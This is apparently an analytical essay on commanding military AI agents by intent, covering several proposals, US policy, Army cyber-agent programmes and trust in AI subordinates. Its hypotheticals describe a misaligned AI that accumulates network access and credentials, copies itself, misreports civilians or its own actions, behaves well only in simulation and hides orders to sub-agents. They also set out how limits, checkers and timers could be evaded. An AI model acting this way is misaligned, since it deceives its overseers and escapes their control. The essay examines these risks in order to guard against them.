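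He describes his approach as centralised planning with decentralised execution, the narrower of the two readings of mission command. In practice he seems to delegate more than execution, since by his account his agents collect intelligence, develop missions and act on targets around the clock, even when he is unreachable.

Nichols runs those agents as a hobby, on computers in his basement, to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can get it. He says the experience taught him that agents can receive intent, though only after he had failed at it and refined his method. He admits that nobody audits him and does not claim that the results carry over to combat. When his agents make a mistake, he loses some money. His experience suggests that agents can work towards a stated purpose without constant instruction, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave if an enemy tried to deceive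 them or if they had access to something they wanted for themselves.

His rule that agents must stop short of physical force is also less restrictive than it sounds. It would keep them from using missiles but allow them to break into computer networks. A misaligned system might find network access more useful than missiles, since it could use that access to copy itself, obtain credentials or interfere with the people monitoring it.

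### How far each proposal would go

| Proposal | What the AI would decide | Where in the force | Use of force | Human role during the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepworth and colleagues | How to carry out its mission, and which parts to pass to other machines | Potentially any military AI system under a human commander | Included, within certified limits | Receives reports and decides when the machine reaches a limit |
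| Nichols | How to carry out intelligence and cyber missions, and later others | Small pilot units with ten humans each | Excludes physical force but not cyber operations | Commands the unit, though agents must be able to continue when cut off |
| Lacey | The conduct of entire operations | The whole force, at least in the decisive early battles | Included | None, once the intent is set |
| Annett and Giordano | How to respond to events within limits written into its software | Weapons and command systems generally | Included, but under human authority | Varies with the situation, and shrinks as autonomy grows |

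These proposals differ partly because their authors imagine different kinds of war. Lacey imagines a fight between two highly capable AI systems, in which any delay by a human could be fatal. Hepworth and colleagues, like Nichols, worry more about lost communications, so they can keep a commander who supervises whenever the link works. Annett and Giordano are most concerned that people will keep formal authority while software makes the choices that matter.

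The proposals give different grounds for trusting the AI. Hepworth and colleagues rely on certification and on commanders' experience with the machines in training, Nichols on a record of performance in real missions, and Annett and Giordano on engineering. Only Nichols discusses whether an agent might hide something. He mentions an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to have a hidden behaviour, and the behaviour survived safety training. He warns that many agents running the same model could share such a flaw. None of these writers works out what would happen if an AI fully understood its commander's intent and pursued something else.

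### What the US government has ordered

Official American policy requires AI to be obedient but does not adopt mission command for it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and correct the system when necessary.

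Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment, because it concerns the objectives a system actually pursues. Controllability concerns what people can do when something goes wrong. Command by intent depends mainly on steerability, and order-by-order control on controllability. The president requires both. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to work out of contact, since nobody can monitor or correct them until the link returns. The memorandum contains no rule about how long such a gap may last.

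The memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that only something that can choose to break a rule can respect one, so the government is already treating agents as subordinates, not tools. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. This counts against his reading, because an AI can obey such a chain without being part of it.

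Another provision requires contracts to ensure that no AI supplier can disable, degrade or substantially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a supplier that objects to a mission. It also means that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model could not switch the model off without that approval.

The president gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and told him to review it every year. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have issued one without announcing it. If it has not issued one, the 2023 version still applies.

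Senator Ruben Gallego wants to keep that version's safeguards. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits it with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, let operators terminate their use, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. The geographical limits and the power to terminate are control measures that a colonel might put in a mission order. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks of changing the safeguards, and asked how a new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. Senator Mark Kelly instead added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*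 (2026).

The directive's scope may matter as much as its safeguards. Nichols points out that it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so most of the agents he wants to command would fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and would update the existing definitions instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends a larger change. Software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would affect command by intent more than any new rule about drones would, because an AI subordinate that planned attacks for other units might never control a weapon directly.

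The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters for its drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

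Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the officials who wrote the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate his existing authorities if no law passed. They described the command's mission as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. That description does not specify how much the systems may decide for themselves. An earlier Senate bill proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which Nichols says would also exclude autonomous cyber operations.

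### Agents on the Army's networks

The Army's cyber forces are the clearest example of agents already at work. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, set up a small group called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to create agents for jobs such as data engineer and analyst. The command now has 17 "agentic mission elements" and cyber protection elements that search the Defense Department's network every day. Its agents have also played the attacker in security tests.

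Eubank said that the task force trains agents to the same standard as people and that humans oversee the agents' missions. His staff discuss every day which risks a human should decide on and which an agent could. So far they have left all of these decisions to humans: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." Under the Army's doctrine of mission command, a human subordinate would share the judgement about what is worth risking. Eubank has delegated tasks to agents but not that judgement, so they have much less latitude than Nichols or Hepworth and colleagues would allow.

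Eubank told reporters that his command had to determine how much risk to accept from agents. Breaking Defense explained that a fast and serious cyber threat might require agents to take high-stakes decisions that only humans take today. In October he said the command constantly refines its oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The task force has also "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

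A separate Army effort, Project Griffin, seeks agents that would read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worried that adversaries could attack the agents themselves. An agent that was loyal when the Army deployed it could then end up serving an adversary.

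The Army's most ambitious known plan is ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that attack computer networks. The documents Biddle obtained show that it is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Agents would find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat or deleting it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets.

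Public records support much of this account. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one example from the Army's slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself to suit each one. In the slides, the Army planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months into the work. But it chose a bid only on 8 October, and the contract was still to follow, so the prototype is probably late.

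ECHOTRIBBLE's designers want an agent that would need something like mission command, though they do not use that vocabulary in these documents. The tool must work on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Once an agent was inside one, its operators might be unable to receive its reports, correct its choice of targets or recall its copies. They would have to rely on the instructions and limits they had given it beforehand.

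## What a commander's intent settles and what it leaves open

An agent inside an air-gapped network, like a captain who has lost radio contact, must work from the instructions it already has. Under mission command, the most important of these is the commander's intent, which is deliberately short.

### Three sentences about a road

Suppose the division has crossed the captain's bridge and now depends on one road for its fuel and ammunition. The colonel puts an AI subordinate in charge of the road, with control of drones, clearing machines and the convoy schedule, and gives it this intent:

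> The division needs a steady supply of fuel and ammunition to take the town. We will hold the high ground beside the road and clear obstacles as soon as they appear. For the next 72 hours, supply trucks can use the road by day and night.

The first sentence gives the purpose, the second the method and the third the end state. The purpose reaches beyond the road to the town. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, U.S. Army commanders likewise state an "expanded purpose", broader than the reason in the mission statement. The purpose is also the part of the intent most likely to survive a change of plan. If a landslide closes the road for good, a forest track could still get fuel to the division. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* makes the same point, that the purpose endures while the tasks may change.

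Some military writers would cut the second sentence. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, an intent should not suggest how to accomplish the mission. It should describe what the commander means to do to the enemy and how the enemy will react, which the colonel's intent doesn't mention. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, reports that Army trainers often saw company commanders label long guidance as intent, until nobody could tell it from the plan. He thought this hurt their missions.

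A short statement of intent leaves a lot out. The colonel has not told the AI how much harm is acceptable. Refugees may fill the road, and the fastest way to clear it may be to push their cars into a ditch or fire over their heads. He has not said what the AI may take, such as a farmer's tractor, another unit's engineers or a field hospital's share of the radio bandwidth. The mission is meant to last 72 hours, but he has not said what the AI should do if the town falls after 40, or if nobody has arrived to take over at hour 72. Nor has he ranked this mission against others, so if a neighbouring battalion needs the drones to find its wounded, the AI must decide for itself whether fuel matters more.

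A captain would fill most of these gaps almost without noticing. She has studied dozens of similar cases in her training. The law forbids her to attack civilians and restricts what she may seize. She knows from common sense that the colonel does not want a massacre to save an hour, although he never said so. Even the law leaves much to her judgement. Devitt points out that commanders must decide for themselves whether force is proportionate, and that international courts have compared them with a "reasonable military commander". That standard works because judges and officers roughly agree on what such a commander would do.

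AI developers have tried to write some of this background down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's models should look past the literal wording of an instruction to its intent, assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid irreversible steps when the goal is unclear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave this way. It also wrote these defaults for people booking trips and fixing code. An army would need its own version, because the colonel may want an irreversible step, such as destroying an obstacle.

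### Misreading the intent and not sharing it

Researchers call it a specification problem when an AI misreads the intent by following an instruction that does not capture what the person wanted. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it does so by deleting all the files. On the supply road, an AI might count the road as open whenever nothing is blocking it. It could then keep the road clear for 72 hours by turning back the heaviest fuel trucks, because they are the most likely to break down, and the division would run out of fuel.

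Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains why a well-written order may not prevent this. An agent built on a language model breaks its goal into sub-goals and reorders them as circumstances change. Told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might set sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then rearrange them when a new radar track appears. Davidovic argues that the agent thus forms its own version of the commander's intent. Its memory may also lead it to treat a quiet sector as dangerous because an earlier ambush began the same way, and an observer cannot easily tell whether it knew something or made a mistake.

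Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake. Her point about intent does not support that conclusion by itself. A captain also turns an intent into sub-goals and reorders them, as mission command requires. The colonel can accept this because he has a fair idea of how the captain will do it, but he has much less basis for predicting how an agent will.

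An AI that understands the intent but does not share it is misaligned. Suppose the AI on the road mainly wants more computing power and wider access to networks. It knows the division needs fuel, and it keeps the trucks moving. It also connects itself to the division's whole logistics system, which improves its forecasts, and copies itself to several more machines so that the schedule will survive a breakdown. Each step serves the colonel's purpose well enough for him to approve it. The AI uses the gaps in the intent much as German generals used the order to destroy the enemy, and it has no need to disobey until its aim conflicts with the colonel's.

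Clearer wording would help with the misreading. If the colonel asked for at least 40 fuel trucks to reach the division each day, an AI that had misunderstood "open" would correct its plan. But the new wording would not change a misaligned AI's goals. The Model Spec, for example, already states clearly that the assistant must not pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown, or accumulate computing power, data or credentials for their own sake. A model that had acquired one of these aims could understand that instruction and still keep the aim.

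One reply is that OpenAI trains its models on the principles in the document, so the text may shape what they aim at. But that effect comes from training, and a colonel writing an order in the field cannot retrain his subordinate. The other reply is that precise wording gives inspectors something to check, since anyone at the far end of the road can count 40 trucks. That check is useful, but an AI that delivers the trucks and also collects credentials would pass it.

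The commander may not be able to tell why an AI subordinate has changed its priorities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted the commander, and the visible result is the same. Lower levels then reassign their units to match, which spreads the uncertainty. An AI pursuing its own aim could also produce that result.

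### How shared understanding decays

Advocates of decentralisation hope that intent and shared understanding will let scattered units act as if someone were coordinating them, but Lythgoe objects that the intent depends on a forecast. A commander and his subordinates agree on it while expecting the operation to unfold in a certain way, and that expectation is no more likely to be accurate than the one behind a detailed plan. Within days, events may depart from that expectation. The subordinates then apply the same words to situations nobody had in mind, and their actions stop fitting together.

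When the colonel gave his intent, he expected enemy raids on the high ground. Thirty hours later, a flood has washed out part of the road, refugees are camping on the rest, and the division has halted short of the town. His phrase "clear obstacles as soon as they appear" now covers the refugees, whom he never considered.

Lythgoe's remedy is to keep repeating four steps: synchronisation, dissemination, initiative and reporting. During synchronisation the commander may impose strict control if units must concentrate or support one another, but relaxes it once the need has passed. He then passes on his intent, in person where possible. Each round of reports lets him correct his picture of the situation and decide again how much control to impose. Lythgoe thinks this improves on the Army's advice to "balance" control and freedom, because that advice covers how control limits adaptation but not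 how adaptation should change control.

He also separates risk from uncertainty. If a unit that advances too far is likely to be cut off and destroyed, the commander should set a limit of advance. If the commander does not know what lies ahead, he should give subordinates more freedom, because they will find out first. This advice is sensible when the commander is uncertain about the enemy, but bad when he is uncertain what his subordinate is trying to achieve, because giving that subordinate more freedom makes the commander's ignorance more dangerous.

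An AI could send reports every second, which ought to suit Lythgoe's cycle, but frequent reports are not necessarily good ones. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the system's inferences with its observations without marking which are which, so the relieving officer cannot judge how far to rely on it. That system isn't deceiving anyone, but a misaligned one would have a reason to, and the colonel would be using its account to renew his understanding of the road. He would need other sources, such as the truck drivers, the division's fuel records and a drone that the AI does not control.

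### Setting limits around the intent

Commanders also add explicit limits and checks to an intent. Each one below could close a gap in the colonel's intent, but each depends on facts that someone has to establish.

| Device | Example for the supply road | What the AI could misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Control measure | Send no drones beyond the ridge | Where its drones are |
| Reporting trigger | Report any closure longer than 30 minutes | When the closure began |
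| Expiry time | All authority over the road ends at hour 72 | Whether it has stopped |
| Abort criterion | Stop clearing by force if civilians are present | Whether civilians are present |
| Limit on sub-delegation | Create no more than four further agents | How many agents it has created |
| Backbrief | Explain the plan before the first convoy leaves | What it means to do later |

A control measure restrains an AI only if the AI's tools enforce it. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that reassigns units and uses whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander granted it. An hour before the main attack begins, the system moves the unit screening that attack. If the AI on the road has credentials for drones beyond the ridge, the colonel's boundary holds only as long as the AI chooses to observe it.

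Davidovic thinks that even a rule written in code gives limited protection, because a language model would still have to interpret when the rule requires it to consult a human. That is true of rules the model applies to itself. Richard and colleagues describe an alternative in which a separate checker examines each command as it passes from the model to a tool and blocks forbidden ones before the tool executes them. Such a checker can stop an AI that has misread the boundary as well as one that wants to cross it, provided the AI cannot alter or bypass the checker. This works for limits on coordinates, times and quantities, but no simple program can judge whether the AI used too much force against a crowd. A misaligned system could also do considerable damage without crossing the ridge.

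They also discuss contracts that an agent satisfies with at least a stated probability. This is a reasonable standard for honest errors, which testers can sample and count. It is much weaker against a misaligned system, which could keep the contract 99 times and break it once, when doing so served its goals.

Reporting triggers involve the commander before a problem grows. In Hepworth and colleagues' fictional casualty evacuation, the commander tells the vehicle to notify him if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. Slowing down to raise less dust adds 2 to 3%, so the vehicle decides for itself and sends a short message. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle asks for guidance, though it goes ahead when the message fails to get through. Such a trigger would catch a vehicle that had misjudged how much delay its commander would tolerate. But the vehicle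 calculates the delay itself, and an estimate of 4.9% would have let it take the detour without asking. An independent tracker on the vehicle would at least expose a false estimate afterwards.

Expiry times depend less on what the AI reports. OpenAI requires each agent to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. Every scope includes a shutdown timer, and when it runs out the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The colonel's own network can revoke the AI's access at hour 72 regardless of what the AI has misunderstood or wants. But the timer cannot undo what the AI has already done or stop copies on other machines. It will also stop a loyal AI with a convoy halfway along the road, so someone must be ready to take over.

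Richard and colleagues would also make the system's approval expire. An agent that accumulates memories may no longer behave as it did in testing, even if nobody has changed its software. Where testers cannot produce evidence that it still does, Richard and colleagues suggest defining when the approval lapses and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The most serious gap in the colonel's intent is what harm he would accept, and an abort criterion can address it directly. The criterion would stop an AI that had taken "clear obstacles" too literally, as long as the AI could recognise civilians on its cameras. But if only the AI watches the road and it does not care about the criterion, it can falsely report that the road is empty. A soldier at the roadside, or a camera feeding directly to headquarters, would make that lie harder.

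When an AI delegates part of its task to other agents, they too must interpret the commander's intent. OpenAI forbids its models to create further agents without authorisation, and requires any such agents, and any that those agents create, to keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. If the model follows this rule, it cannot escape a limit by passing the work on, but the new agents may still misunderstand the mission. In a planning example from Richard and colleagues, separate agents prepare the supply, strike and intelligence-collection parts of one plan. Each part is sound, but they may assume different timetables and positions for the same forces, and the contradiction appears only when the system combines them. A misaligned system could also give its agents orders that differ from the ones it shows the colonel. He would want headquarters to issue each agent's credentials and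 keep its own count of the agents.

Of these devices, the backbrief does the most to prevent misreading. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before spending anything, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The user had never mentioned a budget, so by describing its plan the assistant has found a gap in the instructions and proposed a limit to fill it. The colonel could likewise ask the AI what it would do if refugees filled the road. He should ask the agent that will do the job and hold it to the answer, because, as Richard and colleagues point out, a planning system can produce different plans from identical inputs. A misaligned system, however, could give him the answer he hoped for, and would learn from the question what he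 was worried about.

Adding more of these checks will not necessarily make the colonel safer. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything, and a tired officer who does this is no longer checking the requests.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on patients' advance care directives, that combines many of these devices in one document. The commander prepares it before the system leaves human contact. Devitt had in mind systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as automatic cyber defences, and systems so slow that people would get bored watching them, such as undersea vehicles on long patrols.

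Long before deployment, planners build a simulation from what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather. The commander then works through possible situations with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and experienced operators. They slow down fast events so that people can follow each decision, and speed up slow ones. For each situation, they compare ways of reaching the objective, decide which ones the system may use and what should trigger them, and set out the sequence of actions. They write the orders, check in simulation that the system has received and understood them, watch how it behaves, and adjust its limits.

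The finished directive describes the system and the conditions in which it can operate. It lists the missions the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep. Once deployed, the system compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for them. It records what it does and sends the commander this record when contact resumes.

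For the supply road, a directive could settle most of the questions that the three-sentence intent leaves open. The colonel and his lawyer would have decided about refugees, tractors and the field hospital's bandwidth while they still had time to argue about them, and the simulations would reveal many misreadings before they could hurt anyone. But this approach gives up much of mission command. Devitt expects orders for autonomous systems to be more analytical and to set out many more options and decision paths than orders for people, who need room to interpret. If no path covered the flood and the refugees together, the system would have to fall back on the commander's stated goals and values, which have the same kinds of gaps as an intent.

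The medical precedent is also discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. Researchers have found a good deal of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients cannot foresee how their illness will develop and clinical conditions change quickly. Devitt thinks machines may do better because armies can restrict them to functions they can plan for, and because a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions. That may hold for a torpedo with a fixed program, but it is a poor assumption about an agent that makes its own plans, and for a misaligned system it ignores the risk that the system will depart from those actions. The medical comparison is also weaker for a misaligned system because the doctors and relatives who carry out a patient's wishes usually want what is best for the patient.

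A misaligned agent that recognised a simulation could follow the directive there and depart from it later. It would also write the record the commander relies on to find out what happened. A separate recorder that the agent could not alter, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would give the commander better evidence, but only after the agent had acted.

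## Trust and answerability when the subordinate is an AI

Even with limits and checks, a commander's intent leaves gaps, and a commander who cannot watch has to trust the subordinate to fill them. At a 2019 symposium reported by C4ISRNET, Ben Jensen of the Marine Corps University called mission command "a management of trust". Armies have good reasons to trust most of their officers, but few of those reasons apply to an AI, although an AI can be examined in ways that no officer can.

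### Which principles a machine can meet

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asked whether an armed robot could meet each of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command. Viher (2020) summarises Bunker's reasons for his verdicts in a review for the Croatian journal *Strategos*. Six years later, Hepworth and colleagues revised those verdicts.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict | His reason | Hepworth and colleagues |
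|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can do a task well | Left out of the comparison |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate likely outcomes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | A machine can follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Machines cope only with well-defined problems | Yes |
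| Mission orders | Yes and no | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | The same | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience | No |

Bunker thought mission command was meant solely for humans commanding humans, because machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. Of the "seven Cs", the qualities that mission command calls for, he credited machines with competence and communication, but not with character, courage, commitment, compassion or confidence.

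Bunker's mixed verdicts on intent, orders and initiative depended on what computers could do in 2020. They had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, where the rules are fixed, and he expected them to do much worse than people as situations became more complex. This objection is now weak. Nichols already commands agents by intent, and he cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day. Such models are still better at some tasks than others, so a commander still has to check competence task by task.

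Hepworth and colleagues reach similar conclusions on weaker grounds. They apply the principles to their fictional casualty evacuation, in which they wrote the vehicle to interpret its orders sensibly. The scenario shows that the principles can describe a machine's behaviour, but it is not evidence that a real machine would behave that way.

"Yes" also seems too generous for risk acceptance. An AI can estimate a 12% chance of an ambush, but the truck drivers bear that risk. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) report that the American controllers who direct air strikes near friendly troops consistently prefer crewed aircraft. The controllers distrust robotic systems partly because the machines have no "skin in the game".

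### Confidence in place of mutual trust

Nobody in this debate thinks a machine can take part in mutual trust, but trust in each direction serves a different purpose. A captain has to trust her colonel before she will risk an honest mistake, but an AI may act without that assurance. The colonel's trust in his subordinate is much harder to do without.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace mutual trust with confidence, a one-way trust in what the machine can do within set limits. They think this can be enough if the machine stays reliable and humans keep overseeing it. But in their example, the vehicle takes an unapproved detour in a communications dead zone, where nobody is overseeing it.

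Neads and his co-authors, who interviewed 17 Australian officers and a civilian expert, describe trust as a "substitute for total reliability". Soldiers trust one another partly for honesty and loyalty, but judge machines on whether they are reliable, predictable and useful. They are also less forgiving when machines make mistakes. On one British exercise, a digital map with out-of-date data showed some friendly units in the wrong places. The staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps.

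This kind of confidence is a forecast based on past performance. It works well for a machine doing a familiar job in familiar conditions. Under mission command, the subordinate must also handle situations that nobody foresaw, and the colonel's forecast then depends on what he thinks the subordinate is trying to achieve.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use for trust fall into two broad groups. Performance trust concerns whether someone is reliable and capable, while moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but never accounts for nearby civilians. A system that strikes less dependably because its designers built in restraint could deserve more moral trust.

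Commanders worried about misalignment can usefully distinguish reliability from loyalty. An AI is reliable if it consistently does its task well, and loyal if it has the aims its commander means it to have. A loyal AI can still be clumsy, while a disloyal one can perform very well for as long as doing so suits its aims.

### What trust in an officer rests on

Several superiors have watched the captain for years before she is given a bridge to hold. According to the Army's *ADP 6-0*, soldiers must see values in action before they can base trust on them, and shared hardship and danger let them do so. Her superiors will have seen her values in action, sometimes when she was exhausted or did not know that anyone was judging her. An AI can build a record much faster, because a thousand copies can carry out more missions in a month than an officer does in a career. But the record also goes out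 of date faster. Nichols wants certifying officers to retest a model whenever its unit retrains it, since the retrained model may behave differently from the one that earned the record.

Common training is another reason to trust officers. In large-scale combat, where units often move between commanders, the Army expects commanders to assume a basic level of competence in teams they have never met, because those teams learned the same doctrine in the same schools. Commanders and their teams also share motives they didn't learn in school, such as a fear of death and some feeling for other people. A language model can know the doctrine thoroughly without having any of the motives that usually accompany it in people.

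Hepworth and colleagues expect designers to give a machine the values of the nation it comes from. Nichols's agents don't fit that view well, because they run on Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He also retrains models and removes refusals that their developers trained into them. The procedure is imprecise, and he tests the models again afterwards. He says he trusts his agents because he understands their behaviour well enough to limit the risk with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools. Nobody would say that a colonel trusted a captain if he relied on such measures to control her.

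An officer also has a career, a reputation and possibly her liberty to lose. Fear of losing them restrains most people most of the time, though it did not always restrain ambitious German generals. An AI agent, as Nichols observes, has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Its commander can withdraw it or have it retrained, but that threat would influence only an AI that cared about its own future. An AI that did care could avoid withdrawal by hiding whatever might lead to it, and officers who fear punishment have the same motive to hide things.

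### Who answers for an agent's actions

The colonel remains responsible for whatever the captain does, but the captain is also accountable to him for how she uses the authority he has delegated to her. Nichols points out that tasks still pass down a chain of AI agents, but this accountability does not. The commander who fielded the agents has to bear it for them and for any further agents they create.

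Suppose an AI agent assigned to a supply road creates a second agent to manage communications. The second agent takes radio bandwidth from the field hospital, and a patient dies. If a captain and her lieutenant had been in the agents' places, the colonel would question the captain, and she would question the lieutenant. Both would have known beforehand that they might have to justify their actions. With AI agents, only the colonel has to answer for the death, and he may not have known that the second agent existed.

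Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, not from AI itself. A Navy captain who is asleep during a negligent collision still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Filler adds that decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, while an AI can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. Those logs give investigators better evidence against the commander who used the AI.

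He is right that someone can always be held to account if the army insists on it. But the sleeping captain also depended on an officer of the watch who knew he would face an inquiry himself. A subordinate who expects to be questioned takes care beforehand, and blaming the commander after a disaster does not replace that care.

Filler also thinks commanders may not use a system, however sophisticated, that they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, because the law of war requires them to foresee the effects of their weapons as far as they reasonably can. He accepts delegation to a machine that engages specified kinds of target within defined parameters. Under his requirement, a broad mission order to an AI whose aims nobody can verify would be much harder to justify.

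Wood suggests that people should at first treat opaque, autonomous systems somewhat like working dogs, with a human handler who is clearly responsible for what they do. Armies use dogs even though dogs cannot answer for their actions either. The comparison is less helpful for a misaligned system, because it could spend weeks planning how to mislead its handler, which a dog cannot do.

### A thousand officers and a thousand copies

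Officers mostly fail independently. As Nichols puts it, one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, but agents that share the same weights can all fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that an army could employ either 1,000 officers, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal, or 1,000 copies of an AI model that also has a 1% chance of being disloyal.

| | 1,000 independent officers | 1,000 identical copies |
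|---|---|---|
| Average number disloyal | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is disloyal | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all are disloyal | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Chance that two chosen at random are both disloyal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The copies are the better force 99 times out of 100, since the army with human officers almost certainly has a few traitors. But armies can manage a few traitors by splitting sensitive jobs between people, auditing the stores and encouraging officers to report one another. These safeguards fail with copies. As the last row of the table shows, a second human officer makes undetected treachery a hundred times less likely, but a second copy of the same model does not reduce the risk.

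A thousand disloyal copies of an AI would want the same thing, and each could guess fairly well what the others would do, whereas ten disloyal officers would probably want different things, and each would take a risk by approaching another.

Real copies are not perfectly alike in what they do, because they receive different instructions and build up different memories. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a small model made the same mistakes on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between their errors, written *ρ*, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. The researchers then used a standard formula to work out how many independent forecasters *N* copies are worth:

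*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

This gives about 1.4 for both ten copies and a thousand, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies trading together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

The same kind of calculation makes the last row of the table less extreme. If each of two agents has a probability *p* of being disloyal, the chance that both are is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). That is about 1 in 140 when *p* is 1% and *ρ* is 0.70. This assumes that disloyalty is correlated as strongly as errors on a quiz, which nobody has shown. Copies may well be more alike in their aims than in their answers, since their aims come largely from the weights they share.

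An army could mix models from different developers. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40, which would put the chance that both agents are disloyal at about 1 in 250. That is better, but still far from 1 in 10,000. Other studies are less encouraging about mixing:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.
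- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company.
- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

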